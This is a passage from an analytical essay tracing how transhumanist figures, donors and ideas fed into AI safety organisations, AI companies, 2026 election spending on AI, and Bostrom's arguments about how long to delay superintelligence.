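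Karnofsky remained unconvinced, and in May 2012 he explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. The exchanges of 2010 to 2012 look more like two groups getting to know each other than one group changing its name. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times report by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), instead describes a single community "who called themselves Rationalists or, in later years, effective altruists". The two groups did grow closer, and Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped create, later became a major funder of MIRI, according to the effective altruists' own reference entry, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

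The connection was more direct at Oxford. Ord helped found effective altruism, wrote with Bostrom in defence of enhancement and worked at Bostrom's institute. Sandberg describes "substantial cross-pollination" there, in which effective altruists took up existential risk and the institute adopted their method of choosing topics by how much difference an extra researcher could make.

### How DeepMind's founders met Yudkowsky and Thiel

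Shane Legg, one of the three founders of DeepMind, had the closest contact with organised transhumanism. He completed a doctorate in 2008 under Marcus Hutter, who had devised a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent machine, and then won a prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute. On 31 October 2009 he lectured to the British branch of Humanity+ (formerly the WTA) at Birkbeck College in London. The announcement, *Machine super intelligence 31st October* (2009), listed "Is building a super intelligent machine a good idea?" among his topics.

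About 50 people attended Legg's presentation. The last of his 43 slides described a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s, which alarmed Wood (2009) enough that he wrote a blog post about it, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg was already thinking about the danger a year before he co-founded a company to build general AI.

In 2010, Legg and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, went to America to look for investors. According to *Book Review*, a post on the newsletter Millicosm that draws on a recent history of DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced both men to Peter Thiel. Thiel was already a donor and adviser to the institute. Metz and colleagues add that Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to win Thiel's attention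 by talking about chess. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor.

Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, though later than people sometimes say. He pointed out in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he had joined only the second and third rounds. Hassabis spoke at the Oxford institute's AI conference in January 2011, where the organisers also circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*.

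These contacts don't make Hassabis a transhumanist. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), the history behind the Millicosm post, draws on long access to him. A second *Book Review*, on LessWrong, quotes Mallaby's judgement that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared the assumption that a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single authority with no rival, offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis pictured a small team of elite scientists working in seclusion. He could as easily have taken that idea from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or from the science fiction he loved. The meetings with Yudkowsky and Thiel clearly helped him get started, but they may not have given him his beliefs.

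Yudkowsky also influenced the founding of OpenAI, though he didn't work there. *The end is nigh*, Alton's article in the Spectator, reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start it. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent a careless race to superintelligence, but he helped two of the leading competitors get started.

### Ten careers

The people who moved from transhumanist circles into the argument over AI now disagree about almost everything that a government could do about it.

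| Person | Part in transhumanism | Later position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Co-founder of the WTA | Warned of extinction in *Superintelligence*, but thinks never building AI would be a tragedy |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Extropians' list, SL4 and the Singularity Institute | Wants an indefinite halt |
| Anders Sandberg | Extropians' list and transhumanist organising | Studied AI risk at Oxford, including how to confine an advanced system |
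| Robin Hanson | Extropians' list | Doubts that one AI will suddenly overtake the world |
| Max More | Founder of extropianism | Opposes a pause and wrote the proactionary principle, a rival to precaution |
| Ben Goertzel | Chair of Humanity+ from 2010 | Builds general AI and thinks the risk of extinction is low |
| Shane Legg | Lectured to British transhumanists | Co-founded DeepMind to build general AI, which he considers dangerous |
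| Peter Thiel | Donor and adviser to the Singularity Institute | Opposes regulation |
| James Hughes | Executive director of the WTA | Wants democratic regulation and experiments with public ownership |
| Émile Torres | Early critic, then a longtermist philosopher | Attacks both the safety camp and the accelerationists, and supports a moratorium |

Thiel's position may be the most surprising, since he paid for some of the earliest research on AI safety. According to the New Statesman, he has said that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist". Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky is much older. They debated it in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then both wrote for.

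A transhumanist background is therefore a poor guide to which laws a person will support. Taillandier (2021) offers a reason in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, a study of mostly American writings on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence from the 1960s onward. She found three ideas of how humanity would reach a posthuman future. Some transhumanists relied on unlimited individual liberty, some on the market's ability to organise knowledge, and some on a rational calculation of everyone's long-term interests. People who trust the market will be inclined to let companies build AI, while those who weigh interests over millions of years may want to stop them if they expect the harm to outweigh the benefit.

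The table can't show how common such careers were, because it lists people who became well known. It also leaves out everyone who went from transhumanism into something else, as Dvorsky did, and everyone who came to AI safety from another field.

### Founders and later staff

The claim that people moved from transhumanism into AI is strong for the first safety organisations. Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, two of the Singularity Institute's three founders, met on the Extropians' mailing list. In its early years the Oxford institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, Bostrom, so he and Sandberg made up half of the research staff. In groups this small, one or two people can decide what everyone works on.

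Founders can also influence an organisation through the people they keep. Sandberg says the Oxford institute gave researchers two- or three-year contracts and offered perhaps 30% of them an extension. He thinks this selected for people who "truly loved the intellectual work". It probably also selected for people who found Bostrom's questions natural, whether or not they had called themselves transhumanists.

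The Oxford institute had grown to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic, and by then its recruitment had changed considerably, with doctoral scholars coming from law, engineering, medicine and zoology. Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance, and his group became the largest in the institute. The group left the university in 2021 to escape the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after the faculty froze its hiring and declined to renew the remaining contracts.

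The Oxford institute also supplied staff to Cambridge. Its administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened in 2012. These two cases meet the requirement of a traceable route because they link organisations through their staff, but they don't show that the governance researchers or the Cambridge staff shared Bostrom's hopes for a posthuman future.

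Today's AI companies are connected to transhumanism less directly. Amodei is the best documented case at Anthropic. Metz and colleagues describe him as having ties to effective altruism, and say that he and about 15 engineers and scientists started the company in 2021 to build AI as effective altruists thought it should be built. He had heard the case for the Singularity Institute by 2011, on the call with Tallinn, but that conversation was about where to give money. His paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written five years later, did not rely on Yudkowsky's scenarios. One founder's history is also weak evidence about the engineers who joined later, many of whom were small children when the Extropians were active.

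The same caution applies to the firms, charities and government institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Some of their staff surely came through Oxford, LessWrong or effective altruism, while others came from cybersecurity, the civil service or ordinary machine learning. Naming the few with a transhumanist past does not show what proportion of the staff share that background.

### What a career study would count

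A proper study would start with complete staff lists from particular years, such as those of MIRI in 2005, the Oxford institute in 2015, and the main AI companies, evaluators and government institutes in 2025. It would record founders, board members, researchers and administrators separately, because their influence differs. It would then search membership rolls, conference programmes and email list archives for each person's earlier involvement in transhumanism.

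Anyone counting the people who passed from transhumanism into AI would need to grade their involvement in transhumanism. Running the World Transhumanist Association, posting once to SL4 and reading a book by Bostrom are very different, and a count that treats them alike could class almost anyone in the field as a transhumanist. The count would also need dates, because a programmer who started to worry about AI after using ChatGPT and then found LessWrong did not get the worry from LessWrong.

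The study would also need a comparison group. A finding that 10% of a company's safety researchers had once followed a transhumanist mailing list would be striking if the figure for its other engineers were 1%, but unremarkable if it were 9%, since people who like computers have often liked science fiction and life extension too. The original machine learning researchers at the same company, matched by age and country, would make a better comparison than the general public.

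Researchers should also follow a sample of WTA members forward to see where they went. Even if all 40 of the Oxford institute's staff had once belonged to the association, they would have amounted to less than 1% of its membership in 2007. Transhumanists could therefore have been very important to early AI safety even if few of them worked in it.

Finally, somebody would have to ask these people what they believe. The most useful question, based on Bostrom's definition of existential risk, would be whether a comfortable future without posthumans counts as a catastrophe. If safety researchers who had never been involved with a transhumanist group said yes about as often as those who had, researchers' careers would be a poor guide to where the idea came from.

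## Who paid for transhumanism and who pays for AI politics

Donations are easier to trace than beliefs, because American charities file tax returns and political committees must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Transhumanists had little money in the 2000s. Volunteers did all the work of the World Transhumanist Association, and Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute depended on a few investors and programmers. By 2026, one AI executive and his wife could give an election fund about fifteen times what Peter Thiel had given the Singularity Institute in ten years.

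### Thiel's gifts from 2005 to 2015

Hughes called Thiel the Singularity Institute's principal backer. Thiel made his fortune from PayPal and an early stake in Facebook. According to Timelines, he started by matching other people's donations up to $100,000 between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, and the drive reached the limit. He joined the institute's board of advisers six days before the drive closed. In May 2007 he put up half of a $400,000 matching fund, according to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a profile on a longevity website. These were large sums for the institute. Two former employees stole $118,803 in 2009, which was more than Thiel's first match.

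The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), publishes what its donors have given over its whole history. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated on 30 April 2026, includes these totals, some of which count matching funds:

| Donor | Total | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 | Grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna |
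| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | Co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3,372,000 | Distributes mostly Jaan Tallinn's money |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 | Programmer who helped create Skype |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | Peter Thiel's charity |
| Martine Rothblatt | $25,000 | Entrepreneur and transhumanist |

Hughes was probably right when he wrote in 2012 that Thiel was the largest donor. Open Philanthropy didn't make its first grant to MIRI until 2016, Ethereum didn't exist until 2015, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund came later still. Only Tallinn could have rivalled Thiel, and he had started late. In the winter of 2010 to 2011, Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match gifts up to $125,000. But Thiel may not have covered most of the budget. His matching offers brought in as much from other people as from him, and his lifetime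 total doesn't show what share he covered in any one year.

In those years Thiel pledged more money to research on ageing than he gave to AI. In September 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which Aubrey de Grey had helped start to fund that research. The pledge was more than twice what he ever gave the Singularity Institute, though most of it depended on other people giving too. In April 2008 he pledged $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute, which planned self-governing cities at sea. Patri Friedman, who ran that institute, won his seat on the board of Humanity+ nine months later.

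That timing gives some support to Hughes's account, in which libertarians took over the transhumanist movement with the help of Thiel's money. Thiel was paying for the work of one of the election's winners, but that doesn't show that he paid for a campaign, and an election among a few thousand members would not have needed much money.

### Thiel's break with AI safety

Thiel stopped funding MIRI in 2015, and MIRI now lists his foundation among its past contributors. He has since become one of the best-known opponents of the people he used to support. In private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, he described a modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. The Washington Post reported on the lectures from recordings.

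The institute had changed at least as much as Thiel had. In 2006 it still meant to build a Friendly AI itself. Someone who longed for superintelligence could have funded that project, and so could someone who feared superintelligence and wanted it to be friendly. Thiel may have wanted faster technological progress throughout and lost interest when the institute no longer offered it, rather than changing his mind about the danger of AI.

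Thiel's early gifts therefore prove only that he supported a particular project at a particular time. They don't make him a member of the AI safety camp or make Yudkowsky responsible for Thiel's later politics. The recipients also didn't necessarily agree with one another because they shared a donor. De Grey's biologists and Friedman's sea settlers took Thiel's money too, and could do so without any view on superintelligence.

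### Tallinn, Musk, Buterin and Open Philanthropy

The next group of donors gave much larger sums. Tallinn has personally given MIRI only $4,447 more than Thiel has, but he has also supported it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* describes him as a co-founder of two other existential-risk organisations, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large investment round, worth $124 million.

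In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, six times what Thiel had spent on the subject in a decade. The institute ran a competition and divided most of the money among academic researchers. It has given MIRI, Yudkowsky's group, $412,252 in total, so MIRI received at most about 4% of Musk's gift. Musk's money did more to bring university computer scientists into the field than to support the transhumanists who had started it.

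Musk's later record is as hard to summarise as Thiel's. He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, signed the 2023 letter asking AI labs to pause, and started his own AI company the same year.

Buterin made the largest gift of all, on paper. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute a holding of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent it to him unasked. The charity valued the coins at about $665 million. Five of the twelve donors who have each given MIRI at least $500,000 made their money in cryptocurrency: Buterin, Jed McCaleb (who developed the currencies Ripple and Stellar) and three anonymous investors in Ethereum.

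One of those anonymous investors, who gave in 2018 and 2021, comes first on MIRI's list, ahead of Open Philanthropy. The rest of the list seems to run from the largest donor to the smallest. If the first entry follows that order, nobody outside MIRI can say whether the biggest donor to the oldest AI safety organisation was ever a transhumanist. Some Extropians helped lay the groundwork for cryptocurrency, so a connection is possible. But most people who bought Ethereum early were looking for a good investment, and how people made their money is weak evidence of why they donate it.

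Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the clearest case of a donor funding work it doubted. When it recommended its first grant to MIRI, of $500,000, it wrote that it was giving "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". It went on to give MIRI almost ten times as much as Thiel did. It also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, nearly twice its total for MIRI. Open Philanthropy thus funded both a company racing to build general AI and an institute that came to want such companies stopped, so a grant from it did not necessarily mean agreement.

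### The super PACs of 2026

The political money of 2026 went mainly through super PACs, American committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates if they don't coordinate with the candidates' campaigns. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, three days after the midterm elections, according to Gage. AI Safety and AI Populist groups, which wanted more regulation, accounted for $44.4 million of this, and the Tech Right, which wanted less, for $27.9 million.

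| Network | Faction | Who is behind it | Competitive or targeted races in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Tech Right | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Lost all three it entered |
| Public First | AI Safety | Anthropic's chief executive and researchers; Anthropic gave $40 million to a linked nonprofit | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
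| Guardrails Alliance | AI Populists | AI workers and teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | AI Populists | Led by Rob Flaherty, formerly of Kamala Harris's campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million in commitments (Moore, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, 2025). By April 2026, it had announced more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

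Its filings showed much less. In July, Molly White, who tracks technology money in elections, put the total for the network's three super PACs at $75.8 million in her newsletter, Citation Needed. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million of that. The announced figure covered affiliated groups that don't report to the FEC, and it may also have included money that never came. The network had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, but Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he had no plans to give the second half. Brockman wrote that he felt terrible about the distraction the super PAC had caused at the company. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said publicly that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

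Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and is tied to the Public First super PACs, but barred it from spending the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the super PACs $1 million of his own. The restriction matters less than it might seem, because when a company pays for a group's lobbying, the group's other donors are free to pay for campaigns.

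Most of those other donors are unknown. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, and Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The other $60 million or so came from donors that nonprofits of this kind don't have to name.

The totals also vary by source. The $72.3 million comes from a tracker run by the publication Transformer. *About This Tracker* explains that Transformer's staff choose which committees have known ties to the AI industry and collect those committees' FEC reports automatically. White's tracker shows $79 million across 68 seats. For the Senate race in South Carolina, Gage cites $3.2 million from FEC records and $4.8 million from press reports for the same network, while White counts nearly $4.1 million from AI groups. These differences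 don't change the general picture, but the figures are approximate.

### Results in a Democratic year

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most powerful AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

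Both networks became more cautious after that. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

Spending on safe seats makes a win rate nearly meaningless. CNBC reported at one point that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, with two primaries still to come. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, advertised a similar record of 86 wins in 93 races. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was ahead from the start and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Giving money to a certain winner doesn't change who sits in Congress, though it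 may still buy goodwill there.

In November the AI Populists seemed to do best, with all eleven of their targets defeated. That count includes Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him, so there were ten different targets. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

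Public First's results support the same conclusion. It backed candidates of both parties on much the same platform, and its Democrats won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California while most of its Republicans lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that it spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques through his primary in Alabama. He lost in November in a district redrawn to favour his party. Florida's 25th district reversed the usual pattern, with Leading the Future backing the Democrat and Public First the Republican, and the Democrat won. Party explains that result, and most of the others, better than any position on AI.

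Both sides can cite polls. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue when a New York Times and Siena poll let them answer freely. In NBC's exit poll, which asked about the subject directly, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. People often agree that an issue matters once someone mentions it, so the 56% probably overstates how many votes AI decided. But an issue that almost nobody ranks first can still affect the result of a close race.

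To measure the money's effect, a researcher would need to compare the candidates it supported with similar candidates in similar districts who got none, and check whether the supported candidates did better than the national swing predicts. The comparison would still be misleading if the super PACs had picked candidates who were already gaining. A swing between parties can't explain the result of the Bores primary, since only Democrats were running, but both networks spent heavily on it, and one race can't show much.

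### Transhumanist money and business money

Very little of the traceable money spent on AI politics in 2026 came from people with a known transhumanist past. Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans and Amodei are not on MIRI's list of donors who gave it $5,000 or more, but donors can ask to be left off, so their absence isn't proof. Thiel is on the list, but Gage doesn't include him among the main donors to the AI super PACs. Andreessen once called himself a "TESCREAList", but that is at most evidence about his opinions, and he also has obvious business reasons to want light regulation.

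The super PACs have a closer predecessor in the cryptocurrency lobby. Sledge describes how Fairshake collected an enormous fund, conspicuously punished a few opponents and rewarded friends in both parties. Leading the Future copied this method, and the two groups share a strategist, Josh Vlasto. The shared method and strategist are the kind of evidence that a claim of descent needs, and they link the super PACs to a 2024 campaign about financial regulation rather than to transhumanism.

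Anthropic provides a better case for transhumanist ancestry. Yudkowsky's institute was the first group to alert Tallinn to the danger of AI. Tallinn then invested in Anthropic when it was new, and Anthropic later gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safety. Every step is documented. But Tallinn was one investor among many, and by 2026 Anthropic had plenty of money from other sources. When it filed to sell shares to the public, Hashim and his co-authors noted that it had reported $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of the year. Its political gifts came to about a quarter of one per cent of that.

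It is harder to say whether Anthropic gave from conviction or self-interest, because either motive might well have led to the same gift. The company also lost $80.7 billion in those six months, which gives it reason to reassure future shareholders and to welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. But the rules it supports would bind Anthropic first. Its founders also do not act together in politics. *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reports that one of them, Tom Brown, has become a donor to Republican causes.

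The AI totals exclude Musk, the one early donor to AI safety research who spent heavily in 2026. Shultz reports that Musk had given at least $276 million since July to help Republicans, nearly four times what all the AI super PACs spent. Much of it went to a group supporting Ken Paxton, who lost the Senate race in Texas. Musk owns an AI company, but he also has rocket and car businesses and many political grievances, so it is unclear how much of this spending was related to AI.

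The donors with the clearest motives gave very little. Stan reported that some OpenAI staff promised in July to raise over $200,000 between them for the Guardrails Alliance, which was working against the super PAC their own president had funded. Stricter rules could reduce the value of the employees' OpenAI shares. Their pledge was less than 1% of the Brockmans' gift, and it doesn't show whether they learned to worry about AI from transhumanists, their own work or the news.

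## How one argument about the cost of delay supports both speed and caution

Transhumanists also contributed an argument about delay to the AI debate. If a technology would save lives, people die because it arrives late, so anyone who wants to delay it has to show that the delay is worth those deaths. Campaigners against ageing used this reasoning to demand speed. Bostrom used it in 2003 to argue that safety matters far more than speed, and in 2026 to argue that people now alive might gain from accepting a high risk from AI. The two calculations differ mainly in whose lives he counted.

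### De Grey's figure and the dragon

Aubrey de Grey puts deaths from ageing at over 100,000 a day, or more than 36 million a year. If he is right that medicine could prevent these deaths, a cure that arrived one day sooner would save about 100,000 people.

Bostrom made the same point in a story, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005). A dragon demands people to eat, eventually 100,000 a day. The kingdom builds railways to deliver them, and the king's adviser on morality defends the arrangement by appealing to human dignity, much as Leon Kass defended the natural lifespan. Engineers eventually build a missile that kills the dragon. The king then regrets that they started so late, because an earlier start would have saved millions of people.

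The case for speed is easy in the story because the missile endangers only the dragon. Research on ageing is roughly similar, since a bad drug may harm the volunteers who test it but won't wipe out humanity, whereas a superintelligent machine might. For AI, then, the calculation must include both the number of people who die each day and how many more might die if developers hurry.

### *Astronomical Waste*

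Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made the cost of delay vastly larger by counting people who do not exist yet. He imagined a civilisation that settles the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and runs human minds on computers powered by its stars. He estimated that there are about 10¹³ stars, that the computers around each could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human brain needs 10¹⁷ at most. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ minds running at once. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay forfeits 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom put at about 10²⁹ a second. (Exact division gives about a third of that, but nothing in his argument depends on a factor of three.)

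He offered a lower estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could host a mind. It assumes ten billion biological people living around each star, and a one-second delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom acknowledged that this looks like a case for building everything as fast as possible, but he concluded that reducing existential risk should take priority over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. Such a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate entirely. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

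A short derivation shows where such numbers come from. Let T be the number of years the future could last, s the chance that humanity survives to enjoy it, t the length of the delay in years, and d the amount the delay adds to the chance of survival. If every year of the settled future is equally valuable, going ahead at once is worth s·T and waiting is worth (s + d)·(T − t). Waiting is better when

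(s + d)·(T − t) > s·T

which simplifies to

t/T < d/(s + d)

Suppose T is a billion years, s is 0.5 and d is 0.01. The right-hand side is 0.01/0.51, or about 0.0196, so any delay shorter than about 20 million years is worthwhile. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years is the lowest value the longest worthwhile delay can take for these values of T and d, because s + d can't be more than 1. Even a one-in-a-million improvement in the odds would justify waiting almost 2,000 years.

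The choice between speed and safety depends on how long the future could last compared with the delay. The number of lives lost per second, 10²⁹, does not affect that choice because it multiplies both sides of the inequality and cancels out. It matters only when someone compares work on preventing extinction with a different kind of cause, such as malaria.

In the formula, d must also be the gain in safety minus any new dangers that waiting brings. For example, a pause might become permanent. If s is 0.5, a 2% chance of never resuming would cancel a gain of one percentage point. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also happen during the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs such background dangers against the danger of launching AI. In that model, waiting stops being worthwhile once the safety gained from another year of work is no greater than the risk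 from that year's other dangers, so even someone who counts every future generation has no reason to wait forever. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### Counting only people now alive

Many people don't think we have a duty to bring extra people into existence, however happy they would be. On what philosophers call a "person-affecting" view, the value of an outcome depends on how it affects people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. Extinction is terrible on this view because of what it does to those people, and the loss of the extra people who might have lived in other galaxies doesn't matter.

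About 62 million people, or 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion, die each year. Suppose AI will end these deaths if it goes well. A year's delay then means another 62 million deaths, and it has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to save at least as many lives. In the billion-year example, a year's delay needs to improve the odds by only about one part in two billion.

The 0.76 percentage points assumes that AI will probably go well. If AI kills everyone anyway, the people who die during the delay lose very little by missing it. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that we all die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. At those odds, an early launch would have saved only half of the 62 million, so a one-year delay needs to reduce the risk by only about 0.38 points to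 make up for the deaths it causes.

AI might also fail to cure ageing. If the chance of a cure is one in two, the threshold halves again, to about 0.19 points. The count of deaths also does not reflect how much life each person loses. Most people who die in a given year are old and might have had ten more years without a cure, while the average person would lose about 40 years to extinction. This difference hardly matters if AI would let everyone live for many centuries, because the old and the young would then lose almost the same amount. But if AI would only postpone deaths by a few years, extinction is a much greater loss, and a smaller reduction in risk would justify the wait. The count also excludes the roughly 130 million babies born each year.

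Bostrom had already considered this view in 2003, in the same seven-page article that made the argument for caution. He thought that if nobody now alive could expect to see the settled universe, a person-affecting utilitarian should treat extinction as a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, very important but not overriding. But he would not put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension within our lifetimes below 1%, and such a breakthrough might bring billions of years of excellent life. Someone who accepted this would want humanity to survive and would also want to live long enough to benefit. Bostrom wrote that this should lead her to "emphasize speed of technological development", and that she would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe.

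### Bostrom's 2026 model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out that balance. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play is safe.

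His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x)·1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

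Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. He sets the yearly death rate at m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed proportion g each year as safety research advances, which corresponds to a continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g). The launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years is

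t* = (1/r)·ln[p₀·(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The recommended delay is longest when researchers reduce the risk at a moderate rate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. At an initial risk of 50%, which is Irving's estimate, even this model favours a delay of nearly a decade if researchers can reduce the risk by a tenth each year.

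The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, so that the average person has 40 more years to live. Among 8.2 billion people, that would be 205 million deaths a year, over three times the 62 million implied by his figure of 170,000 a day. Actual deaths are lower because many people are young and most of them will die decades from now. If the formula uses the 0.76% death rate implied by 62 million deaths a year, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about eleven years, or somewhat less because people now alive would grow older in the meantime.

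Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. He lets people care less about the distant future, value each extra year of a long life a little less than the one before, and expect a better life after the launch. He also divides the wait into the time before anyone can build AGI, when safety researchers have to guess what it will be like, and the time after a system exists, when they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. He therefore expects a "safety windfall" in the first weeks and months after the system is built, followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

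Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch of AGI, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He thinks a policy giving priority to the worst off would mean an even earlier launch. Progress against ageing without AGI would be a reason to launch later. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, when it would be much safer.

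He denies that the models support any particular policy, and most of his advice on pauses is about how they could go wrong. A government might halt civilian research but exempt the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary ban might become permanent. He is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over its rivals to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when they catch up.

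### The replies

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced him on AI, but in *Full speed ahead!* he called the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He objects that Bostrom considers how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what else they want, including a future for humanity after their own deaths. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a risk. Bostrom compares a launch to surgery, but a surgical patient chooses the operation, while a launch would impose the risk on billions of people without asking them.

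Bostrom answered critics in the comments on the LessWrong edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The researcher Jan Kulveit argued that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves out both wishes. Another commenter called the person-affecting view sociopathic as a basis for public decisions, and pointed out that under it every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not hold the view all things considered. He includes it in a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories each have some influence over a decision, and he thinks it useful to work out what each theory implies. He added that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

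Both sides have some evidence about what the public wants. A supporter of acceleration cited a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. The critic answered that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they lived happily until they died. Both can be right, since people may care about posterity but less than longtermists do.

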